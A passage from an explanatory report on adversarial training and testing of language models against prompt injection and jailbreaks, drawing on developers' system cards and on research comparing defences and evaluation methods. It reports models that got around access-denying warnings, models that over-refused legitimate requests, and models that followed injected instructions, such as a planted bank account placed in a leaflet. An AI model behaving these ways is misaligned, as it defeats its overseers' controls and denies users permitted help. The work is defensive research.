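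*AutoPI* (2026), which introduces an attack tool built around a catalogue of techniques, notes that the attacker system for Google's Gemini 4 is also rewarded for new techniques rather than new wordings. This approach depends on how well the developer can tell techniques apart. If the categories are too broad, the attacker gets no reward for finding a new technique, and if they are too narrow, it can again be rewarded for rewordings. A developer can check the categories with little effort by having people sort a sample of successful attacks and comparing their groups with the automatic ones. During training, the number of distinct techniques that still work on the current defender is then a better sign of progress than the number of successful attacks.

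## What frontier developers report about their production models

Developers publish most of their robustness results in system cards, the safety reports they release with new models. None of the results below compares a production model with the same model trained without adversarial training, so every gain may be partly due to other differences between models.

### GPT-5.6

OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 on prompt injections from GPT-Red, an attacker model it had trained through self-play, as part of the same reinforcement learning that taught GPT-5.6 its ordinary skills. It had already trained earlier models on attacks from weaker versions of GPT-Red, starting with GPT-5.2 according to its paper and GPT-5.3 according to its announcement. OpenAI therefore often uses GPT-5.1, which predates those attacks, as its baseline.

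| Attacks on GPT-5.6 | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Direct injections by GPT-Red | 0.05% of attempts |
| Indirect injections by GPT-Red | 3.77% of attempts |
| GPT-Red in a copy of a public contest | under 4% of attempts |
| Injections that people wrote for that contest | 0% |
| Fake chain-of-thought attacks | 4.1% |
| Held-out strong attacks and new domains | 11% to just under 50% |

The best-known success rate for prompt injections against GPT-5.6, 0.05%, is for the Sol version and covers only direct injections, which come from the user. Indirect injections succeeded against Sol about 75 times as often, based on the rate in an August update to the system card. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) gives the indirect injection rates for the other two versions as 3.32% for Terra and 2.94% for Luna.

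This is the same contest in which GPT-Red outdid human attackers against GPT-5.1. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe it, and their team includes staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, the security company Gray Swan, and the British and American government AI testing bodies. OpenAI later had GPT-Red attack each of its models from GPT-5.3 onwards in the same scenarios. GPT-Red's success rate fell with each new model and ended below 4%.

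That result can't be compared with the 84% that GPT-Red achieved on GPT-5.1, because the 84% is the share of scenarios in which GPT-Red found a working attack, while the newer figure is the average success rate per attempt. At 4% per attempt, ten independent attempts would have about a one-in-three chance of at least one success. However, OpenAI ran the exercise without the protections it puts around the model in its products, so an outsider would probably do worse than GPT-Red.

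OpenAI also replayed the human contestants' attacks against GPT-5.6, which resisted all of them apart from one that the grader had scored wrongly. But the contestants wrote those attacks before GPT-5.6 existed and could not adapt them to it, so the result is weak evidence of how well it would resist a person attacking it today.

The largest improvement was against fake chain-of-thought attacks, which imitate the model's private reasoning. GPT-5.1 resisted 5.2% of them and GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9%. In one of OpenAI's examples, an agent is writing a leaflet for a children's sports camp. A search result contains text styled as the agent's thoughts, with a reminder to include certain payment details. GPT-5.1 put the attacker's bank account in the leaflet, while GPT-5.6 identified the text as an injection and ignored it.

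An early version of GPT-Red discovered this kind of attack, and OpenAI has trained its models on the attackers' output ever since, so the test measures how well training fixed a known weakness. The same applies to five of the six direct-injection benchmarks, which consist of attacks that GPT-Red generated. The sixth comes from Tensor Trust, an online game in which people attack each other's prompts. GPT-5.6 beat GPT-5.1 on all six.

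OpenAI also says that GPT-5.6 kept its ordinary abilities and that the company used dedicated tests to check for over-refusal. It concludes that the model resists malicious instructions instead of simply doing less, but the announcement gives no over-refusal rates, so readers can't judge how much over-refusal increased, if at all.

### How OpenAI built the held-out sets

The lowest scores come from tests that OpenAI deliberately made different from the training data. It did this in three ways:

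1. It ran each of a set of GPT-Red's attacks several times against a defender and ranked the attacks by how often they worked. GPT-5.6 trained on the weaker half, and OpenAI tested it on the stronger half.
2. In each broad area, such as web search or function calling, it kept one dataset out of training. These datasets have their own tasks and scenarios.
3. It kept the whole area of agentic coding, in which the model works with files, code repositories and developer tools, out of this part of training.

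Robustness on these sets rose during training to between just over 50% and 89%. None of the test attacks had been used in training, so the model had learned something more general than how to resist specific attacks. Nearly half of the attacks in the hardest set still worked.

Splitting the attacks by strength is a stricter test than the usual random split, which would put near-copies of the same attack on both sides. It also makes the result look worse than it would in everyday use, because the average real attack is weaker than the top half of GPT-Red's. OpenAI notes that mislabelled and ambiguous cases prevent any model from reaching 100%. Because GPT-Red generated the attacks on both sides of the split, the test can't reveal a weakness to attacks that GPT-Red would never generate.

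Such weaknesses are most likely where GPT-Red had less practice, which OpenAI says includes attacks that use images, attacks spread over several turns of conversation, and jailbreaks that seek forbidden content. OpenAI doesn't report how much this gap in training reduced GPT-5.6's robustness in each area, but a developer still shouldn't read the 0.05% as a measure of resistance to jailbreaks.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a later test in which agents had no internet connection but had a simulated message board, stored in the browser's cache. Messages on the board, apparently from other agents, encouraged the model to disclose private information or approve improper access. GPT-5.6 Sol followed these instructions in 52% of runs. OpenAI had repeatedly revised the test to provoke this behaviour, so the rate doesn't describe normal use. Still, GPT-5.6 had learned to ignore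 instructions from untrusted sources in emails and web pages, and that training evidently didn't carry over well to a message board of other agents.

### From GPT-5.6 to GPT-6.2

GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, received the same kind of training with an automated attacker. It followed none of the instructions in the message-board test. Its robustness to GPT-Red's indirect injections was 99.79%, up from 96.23% for GPT-5.6 Sol, so about one eighteenth as many attacks succeeded.

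OpenAI followed in October with GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, the models that most ChatGPT users get. Their system card is *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), and a Chinese news report by 鲍, *OpenAI：GPT-6在面对越狱攻击时表现出更强的抵御能力*, gives the card's robustness figures. The table converts them all to attack success rates.

| Model | Direct injections | Indirect injections |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.05% | 3.77% |
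| GPT-5.6 Luna | not given | 2.94% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.01% | 0.21% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 0.01% | 2.87% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.21% | 4.20% |

Astra's large gain on indirect injections did not extend to the other two models, although OpenAI also trained them with GPT-Red's attacks. GPT-6 Sol improved on its predecessor by about a quarter. GPT-6 Luna did worse than GPT-5.6 Luna, if the test stayed the same between the two cards, but OpenAI warns that its tests and graders change over time. A developer that hardens its largest model can't assume that a cheaper model in the same family will be equally robust, even if it trains both in a similar way.

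All these rates average over queries to the defender, so they understate how often an attacker who keeps trying will succeed. Gray Swan's test of Astra accounts for this by estimating the chance that at least one of 15 attempts would work. It used 1,810 attacks selected from the company's public competitions in early 2026, covering coding, computer use and other tools. The estimate was 8.5% for Astra and 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If the attempts were independent, the rates per attempt would be about 0.6% and 2.1%, a 3.5-fold improvement, compared with 18-fold on OpenAI's own test. The two tests use different attacks and scenarios, so the ratios needn't agree, but the gap is what one would expect if a model improves most against the attacker it trains with.

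The jailbreak results for Astra need a similar correction. OpenAI collected biology, violence and hacking prompts that attacker models had written to break its earlier models. Astra refused far more of them than GPT-5.5 or GPT-5.6 Sol did, but OpenAI points out that the older models were bound to score badly on prompts designed to beat such models. Attackers that were not used in training provide better evidence. They wrote half of these prompts, and in a separate test, attackers of this kind talked to the model over several turns and adapted to its answers. The model passed that test only if it resisted all of a given number of attempts. Astra did better than earlier models there too, as did GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna at every number of attempts.

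Progress has not been steady. In a mid-2026 comparison of developers' reporting on prompt injection, VentureBeat noted that OpenAI's April system card gave a single robustness score of 0.963 on known attacks through connected services such as email. The score for GPT-5.4 had been 0.998. OpenAI was already training on attacks from GPT-Red's predecessors by April. In September it retired the test, saying recent models had saturated it.

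Jailbreak resistance slipped again in November with GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, the two models covered in OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026). According to Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), OpenAI saw regressions in jailbreak resistance and partly offset them by adjusting the point at which both models refuse high-risk requests. Some of that recovery may be over-refusal. The episode also shows that robustness doesn't automatically carry over from one release to the next, even at a company that now trains for it every time.

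A model that has learned to distrust instructions in tool results may also disregard legitimate ones. In tests of whether the GPT-6 models respect warnings, such as a message that denies access, the models sometimes mistook the warning for a prompt injection, according to 鲍. GPT-6 Sol got around the restriction in 28% of these tests, down from 34% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI treats the confusion as a problem for interpreting the test, but it also points to a failure that is worth checking for directly.

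### Anthropic

Anthropic discloses less about how it trains for robustness. OpenAI's paper cites the 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 as an example of adversarial training that uses reinforcement learning on attacks from people, models instructed to attack, or real incidents. OpenAI argues that datasets of such attacks are small, so a model can overfit to their attack patterns.

Anthropic describes its test results in more detail than its training. According to VentureBeat's comparison, the company reports separate attack success rates for tool use, coding, computer use and browsing. For several of these, it also shows how the rate grows with the number of attempts, up to 100 or 200. The browser test has 129 environments.

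In February 2026 results for Claude Opus 4.6, attack success varied with the environment and the number of attempts. VentureBeat reported that no attack succeeded in a constrained coding environment. When the model operated a computer through its screen, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without extra safeguards, and the rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt.

About a fifth of the cases withstood all 200 attempts. If each attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, almost none would have. This suggests that the model was very robust in some scenarios and weak in others. Calculations that assume independent attempts, like those above for GPT-5.6 and Astra, can therefore overstate the risk from repeated attempts. Developers need to measure success after many attempts directly rather than derive it from the single-attempt rate.

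The same model did much better in an informal public test. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) describes an email assistant that ran on Opus 4.6 and held a secret, with instructions never to reveal credentials or run commands because of anything in an email. About 6,000 attempts to extract the secret failed. If those attempts had been independent and typical, the true success rate would very likely be below 0.05%, but nobody knows how skilled the attackers were, and the explicit instructions must have helped. Willison thinks the developers' training has made injections much harder, but he advises against any system in which one successful injection could do irreversible damage.

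Later Claude models mostly improved. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, are one model with different safeguards. The agency Digital Applied (2026) read their system card and reports that attacks that adapt to the model succeeded 0.41% of the time in coding tasks, compared with 2.09% for Claude Opus 4.8, in a test with 200 attempts per scenario. The 0.41% could be the share of scenarios broken within 200 attempts, which would be an excellent result, or the average success rate per attempt, which would let an attacker with 200 independent tries succeed more than half the time.

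In the same card, Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 had the best result so far on an external prompt-injection benchmark from Gray Swan. In coding and computer-use safety tests, however, it scored between two older models, Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview.

Anthropic found Claude Sonnet 5 clearly more robust to prompt injection than Sonnet 4.6, based partly on a new benchmark. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, Sonnet 5 refused malicious hacking requests much more reliably, but it also refused legitimate ones more often. Anthropic doesn't attribute either change to a particular training method.

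### Google and Meta

Google DeepMind described its defence of Gemini in a 2025 paper, *Lessons from Defending Gemini against Indirect Prompt Injections*, by Chongyang Shi and colleagues. The company runs automated attacks against successive versions of Gemini, then trains the model to ignore the planted instructions and carry on with the user's task. To explain what is new about GPT-Red, OpenAI, a competitor, groups the paper with earlier work in which developers either instructed an existing model to attack or trained an attacker on narrow goals in a few environments.

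Google has since built the attacker system for Gemini 4 mentioned earlier, but it has been slower to publish results. VentureBeat compared cards from four developers, and only Google's gave no benchmark figures for prompt injection, although Google did claim increased resistance in general terms. Nobody outside the company can tell how much its training achieves without a number, an attack budget and a description of the test.

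Meta releases its models' weights for anyone to download, along with separate protective tools called Purple Llama. VentureBeat credits Meta with results on one benchmark, AgentDojo, which has 97 everyday tasks. Because users of an open-weight model decide which protections to run, robustness in the weights matters more for Meta than for a company that controls the whole service.

### Trained weights and outer safeguards

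Developers usually protect a production model with other defences too. OpenAI lists three layers of protection against hacking misuse: refusals that the model learns in post-training, classifiers that monitor the system while it runs, and later detection and disruption of people who abuse it. Adversarial training changes only the refusals, so a developer has to test the model with the other layers switched off to judge whether the training worked.

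Several of the results above meet that condition. OpenAI ran Astra's jailbreak tests without the safeguards it uses in production, and GPT-Red also attacked GPT-5.6 directly in the copied contest. The Gray Swan result for Astra is harder to interpret. OpenAI describes the tested version as a "safeguards-enabled checkpoint", so some of the fall from 27.0% to 8.5% may come from something other than training against attacks.

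Anthropic's figures give the clearest view of what the outer layers add:

| Setting | Without safeguards | With safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Browser agent | 31.5% | 0.5% |
| Opus 4.6 using a computer, 200 attempts | 78.6% | 57.1% |

In the browser, the safeguards stopped more than 98% of the attacks that would have worked on the model alone. Someone who saw only the 0.5% could easily credit the model's training for a result that comes mostly from the safeguards. In computer use with 200 attempts, the safeguards prevented only about a quarter of the successes. The rows come from different tests, so they don't show that browser safeguards are better in general, but they do show that safeguards can't be relied on to make up for a weak model when the attacker can keep trying.

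The same caution applies to jailbreaks. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) describes two configurations of one model. Fable has additional safeguards that prevent certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity. If Fable blocks a request that Mythos would answer, the difference comes from how Anthropic configured the two and is not evidence about adversarial training.

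Some methods combine trained behaviour with a safeguard outside the model. For example, OpenAI trained Astra to refuse a wider range of requests when the system has flagged a user as potentially high-risk. Testers would need to run the attacks both with and without the flag to separate the effect of the training from that of the flag.

### Latent and embedding attacks in production

OpenAI's account of how it hardened GPT-5.6 describes text or image attacks that GPT-Red produces and the defender encounters where a real user or agent would. The account doesn't mention perturbing embeddings or hidden activations. For Astra, OpenAI credits better jailbreak resistance partly to "new robustness safety training techniques", but its section on robustness doesn't explain what they are. They could be better attacker models, latent attacks or something else.

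OpenAI added activation classifiers for GPT-5.6 to detect misuse in cybersecurity. These classifiers read the model's hidden activations as it runs and flag patterns associated with harmful requests. They do not search for damaging perturbations or change the model's weights, so they are not evidence that latent training works at this scale.

Developers' silence about latent training is not evidence that they don't use it, since they have commercial reasons to keep their methods private and a detailed description could help attackers. But without public reports, a developer who wants to use these methods on a frontier model has to extrapolate a long way from the experiments described earlier, which reach 32 billion parameters for embedding attacks and about 9 billion for attacks on hidden layers. By contrast, developers have already used training on an attacker model's text for several generations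 of production models.

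## Testing a hardened model for robustness and usefulness

Research groups mostly test hardened models in their own ways, so the success rates they report are hard to compare. After a training run, a developer needs tests that can show whether attacks still work and whether the model has stopped being useful.

### A test procedure

Every test should run on the version that users will get, with the same chat template, system prompt, quantisation and sampling settings. In the first round, the developer should switch off classifiers and other outer safeguards. The model from before adversarial training needs the same tests to provide a baseline. The tests then come in this order:

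1. Run types of attack that the training did not use. A model trained on embedding attacks should face token searches, a second model that rewrites requests, jailbreaks written by people, and simple changes of tense or language.
2. Design attacks against this particular defence. Report the compute, the number of queries and the access that the attacker had.
3. Test areas that the training left out, as OpenAI did with agentic coding for GPT-5.6.
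4. Send harmless requests that look harmful, and count both refusals and nonsensical answers.
5. Test ordinary abilities such as knowledge, reasoning and conversation. An agent should also do its usual tasks with no attack present.

These tests will still miss a backdoor unless someone happens to use its trigger.

Testing against one unseen attack is not enough, because the ranking of models can change from one attack to the next. *MIXAT* reports that, on Llama 3 8B, training with MixAT left fewer requests open to attack than training with CAT or LAT did. But an attack that fills the prompt with examples of compliance worked 8% of the time against the MixAT model and never against the other two.

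### The at-least-one-attack success rate

An attacker can try several methods on the same request, so averaging their separate success rates understates the risk. The *MIXAT* team therefore proposed the at-least-one-attack success rate. For $N$ harmful requests and a set of attacks $\mathcal{A}$, it is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\;\max_{a\in\mathcal{A}}\; c\big(f(x_i^{a}),\,y_i\big)$$

where $x_i^{a}$ is the version of request $i$ that attack $a$ produces, $f$ gives the model's reply, and $c$ is 1 if the reply shows the harmful behaviour $y_i$ and 0 if not. The maximum is 1 as soon as any attack works.

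Suppose three attacks each work on two of ten requests, so their average success rate is 20%. The at-least-one rate, which is the share of requests that at least one attack breaks, depends on how much the attacks overlap. If all three break the same two requests, it is also 20%. If each breaks a different two, it is 60%. If the attacks succeed independently of one another, the expected rate is $1-0.8^3$, or about 49%.

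Adding attacks can raise the at-least-one rate but never lower it, so two models' rates are comparable only if both were tested with the same attacks and the same number of tries. The rate also doesn't measure effort, since a request that succeeds after one paraphrase counts the same as one that takes a full GCG search.

### MixAT's retests of earlier defences

*MIXAT* retested earlier defences on Zephyr-7B with this measure. The table shows results for four of the seven attacks and the at-least-one rate for all seven, on 40 HarmBench requests. The two LAT rows are the versions described earlier, one with a penalty for changed answers and one with ordinary training on harmless conversations.

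| Training | Paraphrases | PAIR | GCG | Jailbreaks written by people | At least one of seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.5% | 97.5% | 85% | 100% | 100% |
| R2D2, released model | 65% | 7.5% | 0% | 45% | 77.5% |
| CAT, released model | 40% | 42.5% | 5% | 5% | 70% |
| LAT with penalty | 62.5% | 85% | 45% | 80% | 97.5% |
| LAT with ordinary training | 30% | 27.5% | 20% | 15% | 52.5% |
| MixAT | 0% | 0% | 12.5% | 5% | 15% |

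No single attack worked on more than 30% of requests to the second LAT model, yet more than half of the requests were open to at least one. (The paper's text gives MixAT's rate as 12.5%, one request fewer than its table.)

MixAT's lead is large, but the comparison somewhat favours it because its developers ran the tests and one of the seven attacks uses the kind of paraphrase that MixAT trains on. Its lead over CAT and LAT on Llama 3 8B was smaller in the tests by Hu and colleagues, which included the diffusion prompts described earlier.

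### Why LAT's own results looked so much better

Sheshadri and colleagues reported success rates between 0% and 6.8% for every attack on their Llama 3 model. The gap between these figures and 97.5% has several causes, and results for models in between help separate those causes. All four models in this table used the penalty for changed answers.

| LAT model | Tested by | Most successful attack | At least one attack |
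|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, original runs | Sheshadri and colleagues | 6.8% | not reported |
| Llama 3 8B, released model | *MIXAT* | 25% | 40% |
| Llama 3 8B, retrained from public code | *MIXAT* | 52.5% | 67.5% |
| Zephyr-7B, retrained from public code | *MIXAT* | 85% | 97.5% |

The first two rows use the same recipe, so most of that difference should come from the tests. Jailbreaks written by people, the most successful attack in the second row, were not in the original tests. GCG barely worked in the original tests and not at all in the retest, but PAIR's success rate rose from 3.3% to 20%.

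The choice of grader could explain much of that rise. Sheshadri and colleagues used StrongREJECT for their main results, while *MIXAT* used HarmBench's classifier. When Sheshadri and colleagues regraded PAIR's attacks on the original Llama 3 with that classifier, the success rate went from 8.9% to 54.0%.

The third row reflects the difficulty of reproducing LAT, and the last row uses a different base model. Before any adversarial training, Llama 3 complied with 25% of plain harmful requests and Zephyr with 85%, so the same method had much more to correct in Zephyr.

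Attacks with the same name can also differ. Xhonneux et al. and the *MIXAT* team both ran PAIR against the released R2D2 model on about 40 HarmBench requests. PAIR succeeded on 60% of them in Xhonneux et al.'s table (40% in their text) and on 7.5% in the *MIXAT* team's table. PAIR's results depend on which model writes the prompts, how many tries it gets, and luck.

### New requests

Changing the harmful requests can affect the results as much as changing the attack. *MIXAT* repeated some of its tests with 40 harmful requests from XSTest, a dataset that also contains the harmless prompts used to measure over-refusal. PAIR's success rate against R2D2 rose from 7.5% to 87.5%, and the share of requests for which at least one of four attacks succeeded rose from 70% to 95%. For the released CAT model, that share fell from 70% to 35%.

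MixAT resisted all four attacks on both datasets, which fits the team's conclusion that the general trends were similar across the two. But CAT, which was level with R2D2 on the other dataset, was far ahead of it on the new requests. A developer should therefore hold back whole categories of harmful requests from training, not only some requests in each category.

### Adaptive attacks

Many tests reuse a fixed collection of attack prompts that worked on older models. This takes little compute, but it makes a new defence look stronger than it is. Prompts that PAIR generated against the undefended Zephyr-7B worked on 15% of requests to a CAT-trained version. When PAIR could query the CAT-trained version itself, it succeeded on 55%.

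An adaptive attacker studies how the defence works and changes the attack to get around it. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 published defences this way. They used gradient searches, attackers trained by reinforcement learning, a search in which a language model mutates earlier prompts, and human testers, choosing the approach that looked most promising for each defence. The original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of the defences. The new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

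Three of the 12 defences work by training the model. Meta SecAlign, which trains a model to ignore planted instructions, let through 2% of the standard injections in AgentDojo, but the adaptive search succeeded 96% of the time. StruQ, an earlier defence against prompt injection, failed in every case the team tried, and so did circuit breakers on harmful requests from HarmBench.

These results don't show that adversarial training fails in general. Nasr and colleagues attribute the failures to training on attacks that were weak or prepared in advance. They note that in image research, only training that searches for new attacks as it runs has brought meaningful robustness, and only against the kinds of attack the search covers. The 12 defences they tested did not include R2D2, CAT, LAT or MixAT, which all search for attacks during training. Circuit breakers use no attack search.

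There is little evidence from adaptive attacks on those four methods. Xhonneux and colleagues ran a published "simple adaptive attack" that had worked every time on Phi-3-mini, and it never worked after the model was trained with CAT or CAPO. But they used the attack's standard commands, and its inventors had adapted it to earlier models, so this tested an unseen attack rather than one designed to defeat CAT.

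Human testers are still worth including. In an online contest with over 500 participants, Nasr and colleagues compared human testers with their automated search on a selection of scenarios. The search succeeded in 69% of them, while the participants together succeeded in all. Because this result combines the efforts of hundreds of people, it doesn't mean that a typical tester would beat the search. The researchers advise companies to tell human testers exactly how the defence works.

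A failed attack is informative only if the evaluators report how hard the attacker tried. *MIXAT* lists 500 steps with 512 candidates each for GCG, and 20 parallel attempts of three rounds each for PAIR, so another group can repeat or double those settings. Even when an attack uses a lot of compute, its failure is only evidence that this attack did not work. Nasr and colleagues stress that no such test can prove a defence robust.

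### Is it enough to make attacks expensive?

Defenders can reply that a defence doesn't have to be unbreakable to be useful. *Risk Under Pressure* makes this argument using the work factor, a computer security term for the effort needed to break a system. Real attackers have limited resources and choose attacks that are worth the effort, so a defence can deter them by making every attack take more effort than it is worth.

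Under this argument, the measure that matters is the least compute an attacker needs to succeed. *Risk Under Pressure* compares Qwen3-4B with a version given extra safety training through reinforcement learning. The table gives the share of HarmBench requests on which attacks succeeded within ten steps, and the average compute, in trillions of FLOPs, at which they had succeeded on half.

| Attack | Success, original → safety-trained | Compute to reach 50%, original → safety-trained |
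|---|---|---|
| GCG | 36% → 67% | never reached → 189 |
| PAIR | 98% → 75% | 31 → 45 |
| Ready-made templates | 86% → 83% | 21 → 25 |

The extra training increased the resources needed to attack with PAIR by about 40%, but an attacker can use the templates instead, which needed only 16% more. The training also made GCG much more effective. A developer who tested only with PAIR would have overestimated the benefit. The resources needed to attack the same model also differed by up to about five times between categories of harm, so an average can hide a category that remains easy to attack.

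The attacks in these experiments took little compute in absolute terms. GCG runs on 200 requests took about 3 to 10 hours on one GPU, or one to three minutes per request. Larger models would take more compute to attack, but Nasr and colleagues argue that a defence offers no real security if it can be broken by a day of work on ordinary GPUs. They accept that a system can be secure if breaking it would take more computation than anyone has.

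How much a higher attack cost helps depends on what a success is worth to the attacker. A scammer has to pay for each working attack, so a tenfold increase could wipe out the profit. Weapon instructions need to leak only once, and the people who want them may be willing to pay a great deal. For harms like that, the developer needs to know the at-least-one rate at a large budget, and the average cost is not very useful.

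### Harmless requests that look harmful

*MIXAT* measures over-refusal with XSTest and with 40 simple requests, phrased as blunt commands, that Xhonneux and colleagues wrote. XSTest is the harder test because more of its requests sound dangerous.

| Model | Training | Simple harmless requests answered | XSTest requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | None | 100% | 98.8% |
| | R2D2 | 30% | 33.6% |
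| | CAT, released model | 97.5% | 50.8% |
| | LAT with penalty | 95% | 93.2% |
| | LAT with ordinary training | 45% | 38.4% |
| | MixAT | 97.5% | 74.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | None | 100% | 98.0% |
| | CAT | 65% | 48.4% |
| | LAT, released model | 100% | 63.6% |
| | MixAT | 85% | 40.0% |

R2D2 answered only 12 of the 40 simple requests. Of the two LAT versions of Zephyr, the more robust one also refused far more.

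Testing with only the simple requests leaves much of the over-refusal undetected. Llama 3 trained with MixAT answered 85% of them, but its XSTest score fell from 98% to 40%. The released LAT model answered every simple request but refused more than a third of the XSTest requests. Sheshadri's group had reported that their Llama 3 models answered 99.8% of harmless requests, which GPT-4 had written in the style of the group's harmful ones. Over-refusal figures are therefore hard to interpret without a description of the requests.

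A benchmark also stops being a fair test once it becomes training data. Hu and colleagues found that circuit breakers scored well on XSTest, but disregarded the result because the method's training data includes XSTest.

Counting refusal phrases can overstate how often a model answers. If a model repeats one word over and over, its output contains no refusal phrase, so a simple count would treat it as an answer. Someone should read a sample of the replies to catch such cases.

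Most methods have a setting that trades robustness against usefulness, so comparing two methods at only one setting each can make either look better. Hu and colleagues trained several versions of each method, varying the weight of the usefulness penalty and the number of attack steps, and plotted robustness to diffusion prompts against XSTest scores. At the same level of over-refusal, DAT resisted more of these attacks than the other methods. This is stronger evidence than a comparison of one model per method, although DAT trains on diffusion prompts, the same type of attack used in the test.

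### How the chat template hides losses

R2D2's over-refusal went unnoticed partly because researchers attacked models with the chat template but usually ran multiple-choice tests such as MMLU without it. *MIXAT* ran the same tests with and without the template.

| Model | MMLU, without → with template | ARC-Challenge, without → with template |
|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 56.2% → 55.6% | 55.2% → 50.9% |
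| R2D2 | 56.1% → 47.8% | 52.9% → 42.1% |
| CAT, released model | 54.8% → 55.2% | 51.1% → 43.9% |
| MixAT | 56.2% → 55.9% | 55.1% → 51.5% |

Without the template, R2D2's MMLU score was a tenth of a point below Zephyr's. With it, the gap was almost eight points.

Benchmark scores can miss refusals even with the template on. With it, Xhonneux and colleagues counted 308 refusals of MMLU questions by R2D2, in addition to the 217 by their CAT version of Zephyr mentioned earlier. Yet the table shows no drop in the CAT model's MMLU score, possibly because of the scoring method. Some benchmarks, including ARC, only compare the probabilities that the model gives to the listed answers, so a refusal can't show up. To detect refusals, the developer has to let the model write its own reply.

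Sampling settings also affect robustness. *MIXAT* sampled ten replies to each harmful prompt from its Llama 3 model at several temperatures (a higher temperature makes the choice of each token more random). The average attack success rate hardly changed, but the chance that at least one of the ten replies was harmful grew with temperature, which a test at temperature zero would miss.

### Grader errors

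Most of these results depend on automatic graders, which often give different verdicts. On Llama 2 trained with embedding attacks, PAIR succeeded 3.0% of the time according to StrongREJECT and 17.7% according to HarmBench's grader. Sheshadri and colleagues checked replies by hand and estimated that in some cases most of the successes found by StrongREJECT, the stricter of the two, were false positives. Xhonneux and colleagues found several harmful replies that HarmBench's grader had marked as safe.

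Adversarial training and attacks both make grading harder. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared language-model graders with human labels and found that graders that do well on ordinary harmful text can fail on the distorted replies that attacks produce. Graders validated on one model's replies also did worse on replies from other models and defences. The graders' individual scores were not consistently related to people's ratings.

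Even a small error rate matters once a model is fairly robust. If the true success rate is $p$, and the grader catches a share $s$ of harmful replies but wrongly flags a share $f$ of safe ones, the measured rate is

$$sp+f(1-p)$$

With $p=2\%$, $s=90\%$ and $f=3\%$, the measured rate is 4.7%, more than twice the true rate. With the same grader and $p=80\%$, the measured rate is 73%, which is close enough to the true rate for most purposes.

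False alarms also accumulate in the at-least-one rate. Suppose a model never misbehaves, but the grader wrongly flags 2% of its replies. If each of seven attacks gets one reply and the errors are independent, the at-least-one rate would be $1-0.98^7$, or about 13%.

Attacks that use the grader's score as feedback are even worse, because they can end up fooling the grader instead of the model. Nasr and colleagues warn about this and checked all their successful attacks by hand. If a model is fairly robust, its developer will have few successes to check. The developer should also read a random sample of the replies that the grader marked as safe, because harmful replies that the grader missed make the model look more robust than it is.

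### How many test cases are enough

Running attacks takes so much compute that many groups test only 40 requests. MixAT's 15% attack success rate on Zephyr represents six of 40 requests, and the 95% interval for the true rate runs from about 7% to 29%. The interval for R2D2's 77.5% is about 62% to 88%, so MixAT is clearly more robust to this set of attacks. The difference between R2D2's 77.5% and CAT's 70% could easily be due to chance.

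Those intervals don't account for the randomness of the attacks. *MIXAT* reports three runs of PAIR against the released CAT model, which succeeded on 42.5%, 17.5% and 5% of the same 40 requests. On all 240 HarmBench test requests that don't involve copyright, the rate was 20.8%, about half the first run's rate. Results varied much less for models that resisted nearly all or almost none of the attacks.

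A developer needs about 430 requests per model to have an 80% chance of telling a 5% attack success rate from a 10% one. At the speed *MIXAT* estimates for a 7-billion-parameter model, GCG alone would take about 11 days on one A100.

Running the attacks that need the least compute first makes a larger test more practical. To measure the at-least-one rate, the developer can stop attacking a request once one attack works, so the searches that need the most compute only have to run on requests where the earlier attacks failed. This saves little on a very robust model, where the earlier attacks fail on most requests. In that case, the developer can run the attacks that need little compute on every request and GCG on a random sample, and report the two results separately.
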